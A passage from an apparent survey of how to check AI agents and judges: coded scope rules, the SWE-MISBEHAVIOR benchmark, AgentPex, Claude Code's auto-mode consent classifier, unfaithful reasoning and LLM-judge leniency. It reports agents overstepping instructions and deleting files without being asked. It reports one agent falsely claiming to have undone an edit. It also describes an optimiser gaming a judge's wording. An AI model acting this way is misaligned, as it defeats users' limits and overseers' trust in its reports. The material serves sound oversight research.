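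Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test's descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express such limits, but not how well a developer would foresee the risks. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules from a sample of the cases, they stopped 87% of the remaining risky code. For the robot, o1's rules had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71.

Some real incidents involve limits that a program could have enforced. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools. In one, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month, and six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A rule requiring approval for anything above $50 a month would have stopped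 the purchase without anyone having to judge what spending was reasonable.

In another report, the developer wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. A program can check most of this instruction by comparing the files before and after the agent's edits and flagging any existing line that the agent changed or removed. This comparison would have exposed both the change and the false claim. It would not have caught the agent's other mistake, adding a library that didn't work on the company's servers and crashed the system, because the instruction allowed additions.

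Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity. The proportion among all coding agent failures may be lower, because people are more likely to report a failure that lost them a day's work.

### Counting violations with code and with a judge

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines coded and learned checks in a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks for coding agents. The tasks are narrow, such as completing or testing one function, or deleting one file, so it is fairly clear what the agent should leave alone.

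Code computes seven of the benchmark's eleven measures. A parser checks for invalid code and for changes to parts of a file that the agent should have preserved. Comparing the project before and after the run reveals files that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. This comparison can also pick up text files that changed as a side effect of running a program, so people inspected those cases to decide whether the agent had meant to change them.

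An LLM judge reads the agent's log for the other four measures. It decides whether the agent read exactly the files it needed, changed the computing environment unnecessarily (for example by installing packages), used excessive resources or failed to do the task. To test the judges, three people labelled 200 runs, and the majority decided each label. The table gives each judge's agreement with those labels, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

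| Property | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Environment left intact | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Resource use | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |
| Instructions followed | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |

Agreement on the first three properties is strong, according to Do and colleagues. They attribute the weaker results on instruction following to long logs, in which the judge has to track every action and work out whether the combined result meets the requirements.

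For file reading, Gemini's kappa supports their description. For the environment and resource use, the agreement percentages are high mostly because violations were rare in the sample. Do and colleagues acknowledge that this rarity lowers kappa. But Claude agreed with the people on 196 of 200 runs about the environment, and kappa would have been about 0.3 if Claude and the people had agreed on even one violation. Kappa was just below zero, so Claude flagged none of the violations that the people found. The same reasoning applies to Gemini for both the environment and resource use. The test therefore provides no evidence that either judge can detect these violations, although there were too few violations to show that the judges can't.

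This matters because Do and colleagues used Gemini as the judge for their main results. Their most striking finding about the environment is that one agent changed it unnecessarily in 53% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. That figure depends on Gemini's ability to recognise such changes, which remains unproven.

The coded measures don't have this weakness, but they define scope strictly. In the same kind of task, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs. Many such files in the benchmark were test scripts, which a user who had asked for a test might not mind. On file-management tasks, GPT-5 in one agent framework made unrequested deletions in 24% of runs. When the task was to find and remove an irrelevant file, some agents deleted the wrong one, so the measure can also count mistakes about which file to delete.

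Do and colleagues also tested a path rule much like the one in the date-test example. For code-writing tasks, the rule let the agent change only the target file. Across all tasks, the rate of unwanted changes to a function's code or its description fell from 11.9% to 8.7% in one agent framework and from 16.9% to 13.4% in another. Most of these changes remained because they were in files the agent was allowed to edit.

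Narrower tools worked better than the path rule in both frameworks, and much better in the first. The team gave the agents a tool that edits a single function and had another model choose the tools and guidelines for each task. The rate then fell to 0.3% in the first framework and 10.7% in the second, where the agent still had its general editor. Written guidelines alone had little effect on the overall rate of misbehaviour, which rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in the first framework and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in the second.

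### Extracting the rules from the prompt

A developer's prompt often contains limits that nobody has turned into code. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that finds these limits and checks an agent's *trace*, the full record of its run, against them.

A language model first reads the prompt and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and extracts only rules that the text states explicitly. For an airline's customer-service agent, it produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. It also predicts the sequence of tool calls that the request should need. Further model calls then score the trace from 0 to 100 on each group of rules. The final score is

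final score = min(lowest score on a critical group, weighted average of all scores)

so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a serious failure. In one trace, a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones, but it didn't look them up again afterwards to confirm the cancellation, and it told the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. The critical group of rules about replies scored 85, so the final score was 85.

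Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 traces from a customer-service benchmark that scores only whether the agent reached the right result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on 58 traces, and AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of them (83%).

Many of the violations behind the 83% figure were trivial. Of 723 instances in Claude's traces, 449 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Code could check this rule exactly by testing whether a message contains both, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that future tools should separate such rules from those that need a judge. AgentPex also found more serious faults. In seven instances, OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was.

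The evidence for AgentPex's accuracy is thin. People checked 13 of the violations it had flagged under the rules about replies and found no false alarms, but they checked only two replies that it had passed, too few to show much about how many violations it misses. The scores for replies separated failed tasks from successful ones only moderately well. A randomly chosen failed trace scored lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because an agent can break a procedure and still get the right result.

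AgentPex took an average of 139 seconds and cost about two cents per trace, which makes it cheap enough for reviewing finished runs but far too slow for approving each action. Because it extracts only explicit rules, it would not flag the deletion of the invoice file unless the prompt had mentioned deletions.

### A classifier for missing consent

Anthropic built a learned checker for unstated limits into Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's permission. Rules in code handle the simpler cases first. A fixed allowlist lets the agent read and search files, and the agent may also edit files inside the project without a classifier call, because the user can review those edits later. So the classifier would never review an ordinary edit to the expected value in the date-test example.

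Commands and actions outside the project go to the classifier, which is a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic describes. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. The second stage reasons about flagged actions and can clear them. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

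| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions let through | Data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but adds false passes by clearing some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

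When violations are rare, even the classifier's low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten overeager ones and about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic limits the effect of these errors by letting the agent try another approach after a block. The agent has to stop and involve a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

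In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but mistakenly treated something the user had said as consent to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

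Anthropic also tested which inputs to give the classifier. Adding the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the agent's explanations influenced the verdict. A version given only the tool calls let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This would be expected if scope depends on the instructions, because that version had none to compare the actions with.

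Leaving out the tool results also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

People may do worse than the classifier when they have to approve many actions. In the study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent, and each saw one permission request that had been replaced with a dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

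The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who were. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. The study therefore provides little evidence about requests like "clean up the PR", where the hard part for the classifier was determining what the user had agreed to.

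## Detecting missing or faulty reasoning

People who rely on an AI system's decision often want to know the reasons for it. Suppose a shop gives a refund if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery and hasn't used the item, and an AI assistant decides each request and explains why. A good explanation would be: "The parcel arrived on 3 March and the customer wrote on 28 March, 25 days later. Her photo shows an unbroken seal, so the item is unused. She gets the refund."

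The phrase "missing reasoning" covers four ways in which such an explanation can fail.

| Failure | Example | What code can check |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | "Refund approved." | Whether the explanation is there at all |
| A claim with no stated support | "The parcel arrived on 3 March and she wrote on 28 March, 25 days later. The item is unused, so she gets the refund." | Whether the claim cites a source, but not whether the source supports it |
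| A skipped step that the conclusion needs | "The parcel arrived on 3 March and she wrote on 28 March, 25 days later, so she gets the refund." | Whether both conditions appear, if the developer has listed them |
| A step that does not follow | "She wrote 56 days after delivery. Her photo shows an unbroken seal, so she gets the refund." | Whether 56 is more than 30, if the number is in a known place |

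Code can do this much because the refund rule has two fixed conditions. But if a manager asks whether to move the warehouse, nobody can list in advance everything a good answer needs to consider.

### Checking that reasoning is present

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model using a check for whether reasoning was present. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from mathematics, coding and logic problems. A template required the model to write its reasoning between two "think" tags and then its answer between two other tags. The model earned an accuracy reward for a right answer and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning inside the tags.

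The format reward addresses only the first failure in the table. Any text between the tags satisfies it, whether a page of careful algebra or the single sentence "This looks like a question about numbers." DeepSeek deliberately kept the requirement loose to observe how the model's reasoning developed without prescribing its content. The tags still made the reasoning and the answer easier to analyse by separating them.

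The reasoning between the tags can be faulty even when the final answer is right. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had experts read the solutions behind models' correct answers to competition problems. Only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 contained a correct proof. Requiring a correct proof lowered o3's score by almost 30% but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%. A checker that looked only at the tags and the answer would have missed this difference, because the two models reached the right final answer about equally often.

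### Counting "because" and "therefore"

A developer might try to measure reasoning by its vocabulary, for instance by passing any explanation that contains "because" or "therefore" at least twice. This circular argument passes with three matches:

> The bridge is safe because it meets the standard. It meets the standard because it is safe. Therefore the bridge is safe.

This sound proof that two even numbers have an even sum fails with none:

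> Write the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number.

The rule gets both texts wrong. In the proof, the algebra and the order of the sentences show how one line leads to the next, so the writer doesn't need a connecting word. A longer list of connecting words would have the same problems as the list of confident words. For example, "The train was late because of snow" contains "because" but only reports a cause, without arguing for anything.

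Word counts can reveal a change in style across many texts. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common where the model rechecked its work, and DeepSeek treated this as a sign of a new way of reasoning. But the count doesn't show whether a particular "wait" led to a correction.

A program could find the circle in the bridge argument if the model had to number its claims and list which other claims each one depends on. Claim 1 would depend on claim 2 and claim 2 on claim 1, so the links would lead back to the start. But the program couldn't tell that "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge will not collapse" mean much the same thing, so it would miss the circle if the model listed them as separate claims.

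### Why a gap is harder to find than a mistake

A checker can examine a wrong step because it is in the text, but it can detect a skipped step only if it has a way to determine that the step should have been there.

Code can easily find missing text when it has a complete original to compare with, but language models have found even that difficult. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and most of the 14 models scored below 50%. Finding added lines was much easier. Three of the models scored nearly 99.5% at finding lines inserted into poems and at least 86.2% at finding lines inserted into code changes, but between 29% and 74% at finding lines removed from the same kinds of text.

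Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one piece of text to another, because a missing line leaves it nothing to relate to. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. A developer checking someone's reasoning can't add placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a more practical setting, where judges compare an AI-written medical note with the transcript of the consultation. Each test paired a sound note with a copy containing one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. That fell to 50% to 63% when the error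 was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. Physicians in an earlier study cited in the paper caught omissions about as often as errors, so the gap isn't inherent to the task.

Rewording the judge's instructions and taking a vote over several verdicts didn't make the judge detect omissions well enough to be useful. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, so it no longer had to spot what was missing from the note alone. The more sensitive version of this method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the sound ones.

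A judge looking for omissions in a medical note can compare it with the transcript, which contains whatever the note left out, but a checker of reasoning often has to work out which steps are needed, and that depends on the reader. In a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, a mathematician will accept "n² is even, so n is even" without comment, but a student in a first course on proofs may have to justify that step.

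*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that an LLM often required students to spell out more of their reasoning than human graders did. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on a solution's quality 87% of the time, while the LLM agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. On one later part of a problem, the two groups agreed 93% of the time, but the LLM agreed with either group only 33% of the time. The LLM also sometimes marked students down for using a different approach from the instructor's, even though their approach may not have needed some of the instructor's steps.

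Other LLM graders are too lenient. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), experts rated how well explanations of logic problems connected each step to an intermediate goal. They gave an average of 1.66 out of 4, while an LLM using the same rubric gave 2.47. A developer therefore can't correct LLM scores by assuming that the graders always err in the same direction.

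### Comparing models with experts on proofs

Competition mathematics is a favourable test for a learned checker because experts largely agree on whether a proof is complete. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 problems. The thirteen judges who marked the proofs correct or incorrect had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of national selection for it. Even these judges needed written guidance on how much a correct proof may leave out. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them.

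The team then asked models to mark 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the experts on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when it marked each proof five times and the majority verdict was used. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a program that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1. If GPT-5 accepted about as many proofs as the experts did, its kappa was roughly 0.77 at 89.3% agreement.

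With 292 proofs, the margin of error on GPT-5's score is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish GPT-5's score from another expert's. OpenAI's o4-mini may also have influenced the experts' labels, because for most of the project the experts saw a list of possible problems it had found in each proof. The team checked whether o4-mini's own verdicts agreed with the experts' more often after the experts began seeing the lists, and found no significant difference.

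Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate on proofs they had written themselves, which is a reason to have a different model grade them. Giving the models a reference solution helped little. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 89.3% to 89.0%. A single reference solution shows only one way to solve a problem. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better grading from a multi-step procedure that uses a set of candidate reference solutions.

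Models do worse when they have to decide how serious a fault is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement with each other was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. When prompted in the usual ways, the models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

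Even with the marking scheme, three of the four models that the study reports in most detail gave scores that were too high, by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points. The fourth model's scores were 0.6 points too low. None of the four is among the strongest models of autumn 2026, and the sample was small, with 48 solutions to six problems. The result is compatible with GPT-5's high score, since deciding whether a proof has a gap is easier than deciding how many points to deduct for it.

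A grader can also be accurate on average but unreliable on single proofs. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) marked 840 solutions from 14 models. Across models, its average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The team still recommends that people verify individual grades. A developer could use such a grader to compare models, but should be more careful about using it to reject a single answer.

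A grader can also reject a proof correctly but identify the wrong fault. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, experts and an LLM judge agreed on the verdict with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64. On problems about long paths, the judge mostly reported incomplete reasoning, while the experts mostly reported a different kind of error. A student or model repairing such a proof from the judge's comments would add steps and might leave the actual mistake in place.

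### Recording the reasoning in fixed fields

Code can check much more of a model's reasoning if the model has to write it as data. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system that requires this of models looking for security flaws in C and C++ programs.

One such flaw is a *use-after-free*, in which a program reads memory it has already released. In the team's opening example, a function removes an entry from an index, later releases the entry's memory, and then wrongly reads the entry's name for a log. A model correctly reported a use-after-free but placed it several lines too early, because a misleading comment suggested that removing the entry also released its memory. An engineer who trusted the explanation would repair the wrong line. The LLM judge that read the explanation made the same mistake.

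VERA makes the model fill in a record with four parts: the variables and memory operations involved, each change in a variable's state along each path through the program, a verdict on each type of flaw, and an overall verdict. Eight stages then check the record, most of them with code. For example, a program can check that a variable becomes "released" only at an operation that releases memory.

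Hu and colleagues tested the stages by planting errors in records, such as by deleting a step or reversing a verdict. The table shows results for the stages that match the failures described above. The ranges cover five types of security flaw. A false alarm here means that a stage flagged a record that had been planted with a different kind of error.

| Failure | Checked by | Planted errors caught | False alarms |
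|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with no stated support | GPT-4.1 | 20–47% | 4–9% |
| Claim with no stated support | Mistral Large | 90–100% | 0–12% |
| Skipped step | Code | 59–71% | 0% |
| Change of state that does not follow | Code | 100% | 1–5% |
| Verdict that contradicts the record | Mainly code | 100% | 0–2% |

Code found every planted contradiction, because a program can compare the two fields that contradict each other. It found fewer of the skipped steps. Hu and colleagues give a figure of 91.5% for skipped steps in their text, but their detailed results don't support it.

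The structured record also helped one of the LLM judges. Given the same records without coded stages, Mistral Large did better than the code, catching 94–100% of the skipped steps and raising false alarms on at most 1% of the other records. GPT-4.1 caught only 10–44%. Mistral was less dependable on other stages, with false-alarm rates of up to 26%.

Hu and colleagues also applied VERA to real analyses by six models, and compared it with LLM judges that read ordinary prose explanations as a whole. They report that the judges passed 86.8% of the records in which VERA's coded stages had found an error. In one case, a model recorded that a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) was empty and that the program used it in the next step, but reported no flaw of that type. VERA flagged the contradiction, while the judge marked the analysis correct.

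That case is easy to verify by reading it, but the study reports no human check of the errors behind the 86.8%. The coded stages both found the errors and served as the reference for the judges, so if a judge passed something the code had flagged, it counted as the judge's miss. The support for the code comes from planted errors, which show that it recognises the kinds of faults it was designed to find. They are weaker evidence that its many flags on real records are correct. Each of the six models failed the check for contradictory verdicts in at least half of its records.

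The comparison was also uneven because the judges read a prose explanation, while VERA checked a structured record that the model had written separately. An error in the record may therefore not have been in the prose.

The published agreement rates don't fit the 86.8% either. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, both checkers found an error in 32% of cases and disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA alone had found the error in every disagreement, the judge would have missed errors in 61 of every 93 cases where VERA found one, or 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Mistral Large. Hu and colleagues may have counted each stage's findings separately, but they don't explain the difference.

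VERA found contradictory verdicts in 64% of the records with the right conclusion about the program and in 59% of those with the wrong one. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that models are often right for the wrong reasons. It could also mean that many flags concern mistakes in filling in the record that didn't affect the analysis. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged records to find out.

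Separate evidence suggests that faulty explanations are common. Two security experts read ordinary prose explanations from four models and found that 19% to 34% of them contained claims nobody could verify from the code provided.

### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

An explanation can be complete and valid but still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call this *unfaithful reasoning*, which is different from the mismatch between wording and confidence that Yona and colleagues measured. Suppose the shop's assistant approves a refund because the customer threatened to complain, and then writes the full explanation about the 25 days and the unbroken seal. The explanation has no gap or error, but it doesn't give the real reason for the approval. An explanation that skips a step may also be faithful, because the model may have skipped the step too.

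No checker can detect unfaithful reasoning from the explanation alone, because an assistant that really did compare the dates could have written the same words. Ana and Ben likewise left the same record. Fixed fields don't solve this, because a model can reach a verdict first and then fill in every field to match.

A developer can learn more by changing the request and running the assistant again. If the assistant still approves the refund when the customer writes on 28 April, but refuses it when she makes no threat, it probably didn't base its decision on the dates.

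Hu and colleagues tested models on pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired. When four models explained their verdicts in ordinary prose, they called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of 64 pairs. If a model had reached its verdict by finding the flaw, removing the flaw should have changed the verdict. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models react to code that resembles vulnerable code and then invent steps to justify the verdict. However, a model that misread the repair and accurately explained its reasoning would also call both versions vulnerable, so the pairs are better evidence of unreliable verdicts than of unfaithful explanations.

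## How learned checkers go wrong

The main reason to use a language model as a checker is that it can recognise a meaning even when nobody has listed the words that express it. It can accept "My wife sits on their board" as the disclosure of a conflict of interest. It can tell from context that "complete the form" does not claim that anything is complete. It also has general knowledge that no programmer has to supply, such as that an investment is very unlikely to return 5% every month.

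*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how much this helps with advertisements for cryptoassets. The four axes are accuracy, robustness to paraphrase, resistance to gaming, and calibration. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires these advertisements to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to "deliver good outcomes" for ordinary customers. Both requirements are judgment predicates, because an advertisement can contain every required warning and still mislead. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote 168 scenarios to match verdicts fixed in advance and was also the main judge.

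On ordinary scenarios, the judge was right about the first requirement 96% of the time, while a program that counted keywords was right 52% of the time. For the Consumer Duty, the figures were 74% and 54%. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The scenarios may have been easy for the judge because the same model wrote them, although a judge from another developer mostly agreed with it on the first requirement (kappa 0.85).

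### Leniency

Judges often give too much credit to work that looks tidy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version with the best score. One judge in this work, rating software from 1 to 5, gave a service 4 for robustness and praised the code's conventional names. A human expert gave the same service 1, because it kept requesting memory and never released it, a fault that crashes the program under heavy use.

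A reader can see good names on the page, but finding the crash requires working out what the program will do when it runs. This difference doesn't explain another of Wahi's cases, a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge described the error handling as "defensive" and gave the library a 4. It had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

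Wahi tried stricter definitions of each score and rules that capped the score when a program leaked memory. Over five versions of the prompt, exact agreement with the reference scores stayed between 43% and 46%.

Judges can also be too strict about minor details. One contract contained a stray semicolon and an unlawful 36-month term with automatic renewal. The agent under test flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

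A writer can deliberately exploit a judge's leniency. Sarkar inserted statements such as "Client can absorb a total loss" into advertisements that broke the Consumer Duty, and the judge's accuracy fell from 74% to 27%. With similar insertions under the "fair, clear and not misleading" rule, accuracy was 92%. Only 28 scenarios had these insertions, and the 27% and 92% figures are consistent with 4 correct out of 15 and 12 out of 13, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

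A plausible explanation for the difference between the two rules is that a judge can compare the claim that an advertisement "presents a fair picture" with the rest of the advertisement, but it cannot check whether a client can absorb a loss. It seems to have treated the assertion as evidence. On the stuffed Consumer Duty advertisements, the judge did worse than every other method Sarkar tested.

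The most accurate methods on the stuffed scenarios, at 67%, used small models that only measured how similar a text was to stored examples. The inserted statements misled these models less because the models could not interpret them as evidence, but on ordinary scenarios they did no better than guessing. Under the first rule, the keyword counter got every stuffed scenario wrong. So did a combined checker that used the judge only when the keyword score was close to the middle. The inserted phrases pushed the score far from the middle in the wrong direction, so the checker never sent the text to the judge.

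### Different verdicts on the same content

A judge may also change its verdict when only the wording changes. In one of Wahi's systems, a judge compared an agent's explanation of a faulty contract clause with a human reviewer's. Both said that a revenue target did not belong in the contract, but they gave different reasons, and the judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. The model that rewrote the agent's instructions later exploited this weakness by making the agent use wording in each explanation that the judge was more likely to pass. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

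Two explanations that share vocabulary usually mean the same thing, so a judge may rely on shared vocabulary as a shortcut. Ordinary paraphrase may reduce a judge's accuracy less than wording that an optimiser has selected. Sarkar's judge held up better than the other basic methods on 30 scenarios that avoided the vocabulary of the benchmark's examples. But *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes judges used without adaptation as sometimes brittle even to harmless rewording. In the EMBER test, hedges alone made some judges mark down correct answers.

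Learned checkers can be inconsistent even when their input stays the same. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models decide which of two replies better satisfied a written principle. When the same model did this twice and found the principle relevant both times, it chose the same reply 80.5% of the time. Two different models chose the same reply 72.2% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore be noise within each model. A developer can easily estimate that noise by running the judge twice on the same outputs.

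### How the question changes the verdict

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether judges could tell, without running a program, that it met its written requirement. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models answered three versions of the question. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest told the model to explain and repair the program if its answer was no.

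The table shows how often each judge rejected correct programs from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

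All five judges raised more false alarms with the longest prompt than with the shortest. For GPT-4o, the longest prompt prevented at most 19 false passes and added 267 false alarms. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, but it made Mistral and Claude at least slightly more accurate at judging correct programs.

A likely cause of the extra false alarms is that a request to explain and repair a fault suggests that there is one. Extra written reasoning can't be the cause, because the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. Some rejections may also have been reasonable, since, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a short requirement can have several plausible readings and the benchmark's program follows only one. None of these judges is among the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the rates may be out of date. The comparison between prompts is still a good reason to retest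 a judge after any change to its instructions.

To reduce false alarms, Jin and Chen ran both the rejected program and the judge's proposed repair on a set of tests, and reversed the rejection if the original passed. The average false-alarm rate fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks. False passes rose by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key. A developer who has such tests can run them without a judge, and the result is less useful for code that has no good tests.

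### Invented justifications

Programmers whose code is rejected will usually read the judge's explanation to find out what to fix. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving a testable example. In another 14.1%, it claimed that the program broke a requirement that the task didn't contain.

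The explanations were also unreliable, even when the verdict was right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, it identified the right kind of fault in 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. It described the right symptom at least 95% of the time, but this was easy because the symptom was usually "incorrect output". In 61 cases its explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of these it rejected a program that the explanation described as correct. GPT-4o itself classified the explanations, so the counts may contain some errors.

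One cause is the order in which a judge writes its score and its reasons. Each piece of text a language model produces depends on the text before it, so if the score comes first, the model writes an explanation to fit that score. Wahi kept the same rubric but had the judge give its reasons first instead. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points on the five-point scale.

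This is the largest improvement Wahi reports from any change to the judge, but the count rose only from 23 to 28 of 54 software projects, and the original prompt had already reached 25. The figures also come from single runs with one family of models. Putting the reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying, although the reasons could still fail to reflect what produced the score. Jin and Chen's results are not evidence against it, because none of their prompts used that order.

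### Errors that several judges share

Using several judges reduces mistakes less when the judges tend to make the same errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and some learn from other models' output, so their errors are unlikely to be completely independent. Even a unanimous verdict can be a shared mistake, as it was with Rhodes's four models.

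In *Judging judges*, the software company DataRobot reports that majority votes by three or five models from several developers were no more accurate than a single judge or one picked at random. All three methods agreed with human labels about 96% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and a few of the remaining disagreements may have been mistakes in the labels. A vote might help more on a harder task.

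In Jin and Chen's study, the same four kinds of complaint were the most common for all five models. This suggests shared weaknesses, but the "wrong logic" category is so broad that the models may have been rejecting different programs for different reasons.

Models from different developers do not always fail together. On the stuffed Consumer Duty advertisements, Sarkar's second judge, Kimi K2.6, agreed with the first at a kappa of only 0.16. Sarkar concludes that the fault lay in the first judge's model and not in the scenarios. The low kappa does not fully support that conclusion, because the two judges agreed at only 0.49 on ordinary Consumer Duty scenarios. A second judge could still have alerted a person to some of the cases, though the disagreement doesn't show that the second judge was right.

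The voting rule also affects which errors become more common. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source tool that lets a developer require a majority, a unanimous verdict or one vote. If one vote is enough to flag a reply, and three judges each wrongly flag 5% of good replies independently of one another, the panel will wrongly flag about 14% of them.

### Whether a more elaborate grader helps

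*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, compared five designs for a judge that scores one reply at a time. It used five language models and four expert-graded benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests. The simplest design gave the judge a single rubric. The other four presented the criteria as a list of items, split them up, used a model to help write the prompt, or used the program DSPy to search for a better prompt.

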